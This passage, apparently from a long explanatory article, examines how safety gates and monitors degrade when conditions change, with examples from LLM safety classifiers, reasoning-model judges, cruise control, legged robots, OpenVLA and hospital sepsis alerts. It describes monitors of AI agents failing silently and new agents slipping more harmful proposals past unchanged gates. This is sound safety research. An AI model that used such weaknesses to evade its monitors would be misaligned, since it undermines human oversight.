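For example, suppose engineers calibrated the reactor's gate in winter on 100 harmful proposals, 80 with cold coolant and 20 with warm. The gate missed 2 of the cold-water cases and 6 of the warm-water ones, a miss rate of 8 per cent. In summer, 80 per cent of harmful proposals come with warm coolant. Each old case gets a weight equal to its type's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.25 for cold and 4 for warm:

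```
(2 × 0.25 + 6 × 4) / (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4) = 24.5 / 100
```

The expected miss rate is now 24.5 per cent, so the engineers need a lower threshold. Lowering it works if only the mix of inputs has changed, but it can't correct for scale, which makes the same proposal more dangerous than before.

Nobody can simply count types of text input, so Leong's system trained a small classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It used the hundreds or thousands of numbers with which a safety classifier represents each text. Old inputs that resembled new ones received more weight, within limits of 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, the small classifier separated old from new perfectly, so every old input received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because equal weights change nothing, the recalibration had no real effect.

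Despite the failure, the software still produced a threshold and reported no error. Engineers often check such methods by their effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted sample. Here it was 300 out of 300 because the method had stopped distinguishing between cases, although that result can look ideal.

Having too many numbers and too few examples was part of the cause. When Leong randomly split unchanged inputs for one of the affected classifiers into two groups, the small classifier still told them apart with 94 per cent accuracy on its training data. It did little better than guessing on inputs it hadn't seen, so testing it on unseen data would expose this kind of failure.

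Compressing each text's representation to 32 numbers partly repaired the method. Leong measured coverage, which is how often the set of labels the system considers plausible includes the right one, against a target of 90 per cent. On published prompts designed to get round safeguards, coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent for Llama Guard 3 and from 69 to 89.5 per cent for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the method failed again for both models.

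Leong didn't measure whether the repair restored coverage after other kinds of change. The old cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so more had changed than the method is meant to handle. A system can also raise its coverage by listing both "harmful" and "harmless" as plausible, which leaves the decision to someone else. The study didn't measure how often this happened.

### When a judge returns no score

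A judge can also stop working because its output limit is set too low. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and it counts towards that limit. Leong asked three such models from 2025, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 100 prompts with a limit of 16 tokens (pieces of words). None returned a valid score, because the hidden reasoning used up the limit. With a limit of 500 tokens, two models scored every prompt and the third scored 99.

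The effect of an empty answer depends on how the gate handles it. Leong's software initially recorded empty answers as the highest risk score, so several models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. A gate that treated empty answers as safe would let everything through. A gate that followed Zabolotnii's rule would block the action, because the rule blocks any action that doesn't get a pass. Engineers should also count missing scores separately, because replacing them with a default value makes a broken judge look like a change in the traffic.

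### Learning from mistakes

Adaptive conformal methods, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, don't need a model of what has changed. They move the threshold after each observed outcome. Applied to a gate's miss rate, the rule is

```
new threshold = old threshold + step × (target miss rate − miss)
```

Here "miss" is 1 if the gate allowed the latest harmful action and 0 if it caught it. With a target miss rate of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the threshold by 0.045 and each catch raises it by 0.005, so nine catches offset one miss.

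If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. Below 0 the gate blocks everything, so the threshold rises, and above 1 it allows everything, so the threshold falls. After T harmful actions, the average miss rate is therefore within (1 + step)/(step × T) of the target, which is about 2 percentage points for 1,000 harmful actions. This bound holds however conditions change and doesn't require exchangeability.

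Such a rule could suit a spam filter, where a mistake does little harm and users soon report it. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. Suppose the threshold is 0.44 when drift suddenly makes every harmful action score 0.2. The gate would miss six in a row before the threshold fell below 0.2, which in the reactor could mean six burst vessels. The rule then raises the threshold after each catch until the gate misses another harmful action, because it is designed to hold the miss rate at the target rather than at zero.

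Setting the target to zero would stop the threshold from rising, but the gate would still need an accident before it became stricter. Where a single error is catastrophic, engineers have to learn from less harmful events. For example, the reactor's gate could count any batch that passes 176 °C as a miss and adjust before one reaches 180 °C. This helps with gradual drift, such as scale, if near misses become more common before accidents do, but it doesn't help with sudden failures, such as a valve sticking shut.

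### Tighten, fall back or stop

Engineers can tighten the gate when they know what has changed and by how much. For example, if scale adds 3 °C to the reactor's cooling allowance, they can switch at 169 °C instead of 172 °C. Lowering a judge's threshold is less useful if drift has made its scores uninformative, because the gate then blocks good and bad actions almost at random.

When the gate's estimates are no longer reliable, a fallback is safer, provided the same change hasn't damaged the fallback too. Full cooling works without the gate's predictions but still depends on the coils. A coding agent could go back to asking its user for approval, although the testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

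If no fallback works, the system should stop, but an aircraft in flight or a reactor mid-batch may not be able to. Engineers therefore need to check the operating conditions and the fallback before an episode begins, while they can still refuse to start it.

The response also depends on how reliable the alarm is. Leong suggests investigating alarms caused by harmless changes in traffic instead of acting on them automatically. For a software agent, this could mean labelling a sample of recent actions before changing the threshold. The reactor's operators may have to start cooling before they investigate, because labelling could take longer than the time left in the batch.

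Hodge and colleagues list calling an operator, falling back to reduced performance and retraining as possible responses. Retraining is the slowest and also requires updating the monitor and the safety case. A new model may score the same inputs differently, so engineers have to collect new reference scores and recalibrate the threshold before returning the gate to service.

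## How gates have performed when conditions changed

Suppose scale on the reactor's cooling coils increases the temperature rise after full cooling starts from 6 to 12 °C. The gate still switches to full cooling at 172 °C. A batch just below 172 °C at one check can gain 2 °C before the next check and another 12 °C after full cooling starts, so it can reach almost 186 °C. Every component works as specified, but the engineers measured the 6 °C rise on clean coils. With scale on the coils, the gate has to switch at 166 °C.

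In this case the equipment changed, but in others the inputs or the agent change. A gate can withstand one kind of change and fail under another. The switching rule protects the reactor from any agent, but it depends on the coils. A judge with a calibrated threshold also depends on the agent, because engineers set the threshold using harmful actions that a particular agent proposed.

### A heavier car

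Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed unless it gets too close to the car ahead. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, placed filters between 12 such controllers and a simulated car. The filters predict the car's state a tenth of a second ahead and change the command as little as possible to keep a safe gap, which is 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Because predictions are never exact, some of the filters add a margin. The researchers compared predictions with 500 recorded steps of the standard car and set the margin at 0.092, enough to cover about 90 per cent of the errors. (The figure combines errors in metres and in metres per second.)

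They then made the car 20 per cent heavier, put it on a 3-degree slope, or did both and also weakened its response to commands. The car ahead either braked or repeatedly slowed and sped up. They tested each filter in 2,400 episodes of up to 50 seconds, a quarter of them with the standard car on a level road. An episode was safe if the car kept the required gap throughout.

| Filter | Safe episodes | Steps with a corrected command |
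|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | – |
| Barrier condition, one model of the car | 74.4% | 8.1% |
| Eight models, margin of 0.092 | 88.9% | 6.5% |
| Up to eight models, margin that grows with recent errors | 94.3% | 6.6% |
| Eight models, margin of 0.45 | 95.3% | 6.8% |
| Barrier condition, eight models | 99.0% | 8.0% |

Without a filter, 904 episodes ended in a collision, but none did with any of the filters. The remaining failures were therefore cases where the gap became too short.

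The barrier condition lets the safety margin shrink by at most a fifth per step. Requiring this condition to hold for eight models instead of one raised the share of safe episodes from 74.4 to 99.0 per cent without making corrections more frequent. But the eight models covered every weight, slope and response in the test. The result therefore shows how well a filter can cope with changes its designers have listed, and is little evidence of how it would handle a car heavier than any in the models.

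The extra weight increased unsafe episodes the most. With the margin of 0.45, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 1.0 per cent for the standard car to 12.2 per cent for the heavier one. No episodes were unsafe when the slope was the only change. The slope made the task easier even without a filter, presumably because it ran uphill and slowed the car. With all three changes, 5.7 per cent of episodes were unsafe.

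Calibration could meet its target while the car still got too close. In a separate test of ordinary cruising, the 0.092 margin covered 97 per cent of prediction errors. But in 120 simulated drives behind a braking car, every drive had at least one error larger than the margin, and 21 per cent of the drives were unsafe. Nearly all the large errors occurred while the car ahead was braking or speeding up, because the predictions assumed its speed was constant. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared loses 0.4 metres per second in a tenth of a second, more than four times the margin. When Zhou and colleagues later added braking and acceleration to the predictions, the largest error fell to 0.0035.

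In a further test, updating the margin during the drive was no better than choosing a good one beforehand. A fixed margin that the researchers had tuned on separate drives kept 162 of 180 episodes safe, and the adaptive filter kept 158, a difference that could be due to chance. They also set a minimum for two other adaptive margins, which raised the share of errors covered from about 84 to over 90 per cent but didn't change the outcome of any episode.

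### Unfamiliar maps

A robot can meet a new arrangement of obstacles even if its motors and sensors are unchanged. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) tested a filter for a four-legged robot that navigates with a laser scanner. Before each command, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot then slowed to a stop, and checks for collisions at 20 moments during the stop. If the stop would fail, the filter corrects the command. The robot trained with this filter on five simulated maps of round obstacles.

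Cinun and Hu then moved it to three new simulated maps. One had more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas, one had narrower passages, and the hardest had obstacles of new sizes and shapes with even tighter gaps. They also ran a physical Unitree Go2 robot on two real layouts. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal:

| Map | SAFTER | Filter that checks only the present state | No filter |
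|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps | 99.7% | 90.1% | – |
| More obstacles | 98.8% | 69.0% | 34.2% |
| Narrower passages | 88.6% | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| New shapes, tightest gaps | 61.4% | 33.8% | 17.4% |
| Real layout 1 | 73.3% | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Real layout 2 | 76.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% |

Looking ahead to a full stop helped on every map, but the failure rate with SAFTER still rose from 0.3 to 38.6 per cent. None of its simulated runs timed out. The failed runs ended when the robot hit an obstacle or a wall, or fell over, so the filter was protecting the robot too little rather than being too cautious.

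The results on the physical robot are less precise because each layout had only 30 trials. SAFTER's true success rate could be from about 54 to 90 per cent. The real layouts also differed from the simulated ones, so the figures don't separate the effect of real hardware from that of a new map.

During training, the robot lost reward whenever the filter corrected it, which taught it to avoid corrections but made it worse in some unfamiliar places. Removing this penalty raised success on the hardest new map from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent, but lowered it from 98.8 to 95.6 per cent on the easiest. Fewer corrections on familiar maps therefore don't reliably predict how well the robot and filter will work elsewhere.

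### A good ranking but a poor alarm

When a robot's policy is a large neural network, engineers may have no simple model of what it will do next, but they can look for signs of trouble in the network's internal values. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tried this with OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. In five simulated tasks, with 100 runs per condition, covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent.

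A simple classifier trained to recognise the last steps before a failure separated them from earlier steps in the failed runs with an AUC of 0.972, close to perfect. Measuring how much the arm's movements varied when the image was slightly altered gave an AUC of 0.496, no better than guessing. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.689 when the image was shifted instead of partly covered.

For the alarm, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs. Those runs still averaged 3.3 separate warnings each. Warnings were active for only 2.6 per cent of steps, but each run had more than a hundred steps. Some undisturbed runs also ended in failure, so some of the warnings may have been correct. Even so, a gate that stopped the arm at each warning would interrupt almost every task.

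The AUC of 0.972 is probably inflated as well. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same tasks, with the same starting positions and random seed, so it may partly have recognised familiar scenes. They describe the result as evidence that the network contains a signal, not that anyone can yet use it to predict failures in new runs.

### Adding examples of the change

Engineers can try to prepare a monitor for new conditions by including disturbed examples when they build it. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for SAFE, an existing failure detector that also uses a robot model's internal values. They put extra objects in the scene, reworded the instructions, and ran the robot again. They used these runs to train the detector, calibrate its threshold, or both. They then tested it under stronger changes, including new objects and tasks, clutter,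 different lighting and different starting positions.

The original detector did badly on a real robot arm controlled by a model called π0. With a threshold meant to give false alarms on about 10 per cent of successful runs, its F1 score was 0.17. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. About 58 per cent of the test runs failed, so a score of 0.17 means the detector missed at least three-quarters of the failures. SAFECAST raised the score to 0.30, which implies that the detector still missed more than half of the failures.

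Averaged over a range of thresholds, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. A detector that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73. SAFECAST did better with a related model, π0-FAST, scoring 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the original detector and 0.77 for always predicting failure. The study has no scores for unchanged conditions, so it doesn't show how much the changes reduced accuracy.

Measured by F1, retraining the detector helped more than recalibrating its threshold. With π0 on the real arm, using the disturbed runs only for training raised F1 to 0.58, while using them only for calibration raised it to 0.45. Calibration did better in three of the four combinations of model and setting on a second measure, which is based on how well the detector separated successes from failures across thresholds.

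Simulated runs also helped. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on disturbed runs of the real arm scored 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one that used only real runs. This matters because a simulator can produce thousands of failures without breaking anything.

But adding more kinds of disturbance didn't keep improving the detector. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried new lighting, differently coloured tables and sentences in the passive voice, and pooling all of these generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and reworded instructions.

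Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, had found something similar for the choice of threshold. They built 24 monitors for image classifiers and exposed each to nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar objects, three distortions such as blur, and three kinds of deliberate attack. For every monitor and threat, they chose the threshold in four ways:

- from ordinary images only
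- from ordinary images and examples of the threat they were about to test
- from ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- from ordinary images and examples of all nine

One way they scored a threshold was

```
√(share of wrong outputs rejected × share of correct outputs accepted)
```

A monitor that rejects everything scores 0, because it accepts no correct outputs.

Thresholds set using only examples of the coming threat did best. Adding examples of the other eight threats made them worse, and with those included, examples of the coming threat no longer helped. When the threat was unknown, thresholds set using ordinary images alone did best. The paper ranks the methods without giving typical error rates, so it doesn't show how much less protection the wrong threshold would give. The tests used stored images, not a working vehicle or robot.

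In one of their examples, the scores of both correct and wrong outputs varied so widely across the eight other threats that no threshold suited the ninth. The threshold from one scoring rule rejected too much, and the threshold from another let too many errors through. Dang and colleagues suggest that examples from a narrower family of threats might work better. For the reactor, batches with lightly fouled coils would probably be more useful than a large collection of unrelated faults.

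### Replacing the agent

Developers often upgrade the model behind an agent without changing the gate. Suppose the old reactor agent makes 100 harmful proposals a week, mostly abrupt cuts in coolant, and a judge misses 5 per cent of them. A newer agent makes only 20, but it proposes cutting the coolant gradually, and the judge misses 25 per cent. Five harmful proposals still get through each week, so the accident record looks the same. However, the gate now catches only 75 per cent of harmful proposals, down from 95 per cent, and if a later version makes 100 such proposals a week, 25 will get through.

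None of the robot or driving studies upgraded an agent and then measured its gate again. Two of them did test one filter with several agents, which gives some idea of what a replacement could do. In the cruise-control study, all the controllers faced the same conditions with the same adaptive filter:

| Controller | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| Standard car-following formula | 0 of 200 |
| Trained to imitate recorded driving | 19 of 600 (3.2%) |
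| Reinforcement learning, first method (IQL) | 36 of 800 (4.5%) |
| Reinforcement learning, second method (CQL) | 83 of 800 (10.4%) |

If a company replaced an imitation-trained controller with one from the last group, the number of unsafe episodes could more than triple even if the filter stayed the same.

The difference was much larger for the four-legged robot. Cinun and Hu trained one version with exact information about how the filter would alter each command, and another with a cruder approximation. Both used the same filter after training. On the hardest map, the version trained with exact information reached its goal in 61.4 per cent of runs, and the other did so in 6.2 per cent. An agent can steer into places where no safe command is left, or where the filter's predictions are poor.

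Changing the gate can invalidate its calibration too. Zhou and colleagues point out that a new margin changes how the car drives, which changes the errors the filter will encounter. Engineers who calibrate a margin on whole drives therefore need new drives each time they change it, and those drives may call for yet another margin.

After an upgrade, engineers need harmful proposals from the new agent to measure how often the gate misses them. Under the earlier rule, 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 per cent requires 29 such proposals. An agent that makes ten a week in service would take about three weeks to produce them, and the miss rate would be unknown until then. Running the new agent in a simulator or sandbox before release would be faster, provided it behaves there as it does in use.

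### Sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model is a monitor, since it only alerts staff.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts from shortly before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with those three weeks after it:

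| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the absence of healthier patients can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have had an alert, the share would have risen only to 14 per cent, so the rest of the rise came from additional alerts.

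The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. The study counted alerts without checking them against diagnoses, so nobody knows how many of the additional alerts were false. Even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

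The model also did poorly outside the pandemic's first wave. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Over a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases, and 7.6 per cent of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. The study has no earlier figures for these departments, so it can't show whether the model got worse or never worked well there. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models scored lower and less consistently in outside tests than in the company's own.

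Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals can train this version on their own patients, whereas the first used the same fixed weights everywhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions side by side on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version was better in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The old figures are still relevant because more than 100 organisations were using the first version in August 2025.

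Even with local training, hospitals needed different thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. With the right threshold for each site, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

Those figures count each patient once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version across about 32,000 hospital stays, using each patient's highest score before sepsis began. Judging every score separately gave an AUC of 0.62, and only 4 per cent of the positive predictions were correct. Nurses receive alerts as they come, so the second calculation is closer to their experience. According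 to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one health system acknowledged 13 per cent of sepsis alerts in 2023.

### Which errors rose, and which guarantees failed

The studies measure different outcomes, so their percentages can't be used to rank the changes by danger. A heavier car needs more distance to brake, tighter gaps leave a robot less room to stop, and a fouled reactor heats up further before cooling takes hold. Each of these changes shrinks the set of states from which the fallback can still work, while the uphill road enlarged it. The black rectangle instead did harm by hiding visual information that OpenVLA needed. Engineers could first test changes that weaken the fallback or leave it less room.

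In the tests of physical control, harm rose while the gates remained fairly permissive, and the failure detector on the real arm missed most failures. At the hospitals, the visible change was a rise in alerts, which nurses noticed within weeks because each extra alert interrupted them. If a model had started to miss more cases, a hospital would have had to compare its alerts with later diagnoses to find out.

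Formal guarantees gave limited protection, because the changes affected the assumptions behind them. Zhou and colleagues proved that a margin calibrated to cover 90 per cent of errors still covers at least

```
90% − ε
```

of them after conditions change. Here ε is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of errors. If some range of errors had a probability of 5 per cent before and 30 per cent now, ε is at least 25 per cent and the guarantee drops to 65 per cent or less. The researchers didn't estimate ε for their tests. The bound also covers one step at a time and is an average over possible calibration sets, so it doesn't limit the risk over a whole drive.

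Their safety argument also holds only if the final command satisfies the filter's condition, even when the filter falls back on maximum braking. In one set of 180 drives, the filter fell back on maximum braking on 1,224 steps. No available command satisfied the condition on 812 of those steps, and the gap was too short on 439 of the 812.

Cinun and Hu proved that their robot stays safe if the filter's condition holds continuously and the robot moves as the model predicts. But the real controller chooses a command only ten times a second and models the robot as a point with a direction on a flat surface. The failure rate on the hardest map was 38.6 per cent, so the assumptions clearly didn't hold in many runs, though the results don't show which one failed. Rajaprakash and colleagues do not claim that their disturbed examples restore the conformal guarantee, because new conditions may not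 be exchangeable with the examples.

The reactor's guarantee is easier to repair because it depends on a few measurable numbers. Between batches, the operators could fill the vessel with a harmless liquid, heat it, open the coolant valve fully and record how far the temperature continues to rise. This liquid gives off no heat of reaction, so the engineers would have to compare the result with that of the same test on clean coils and adjust the 6 °C accordingly.
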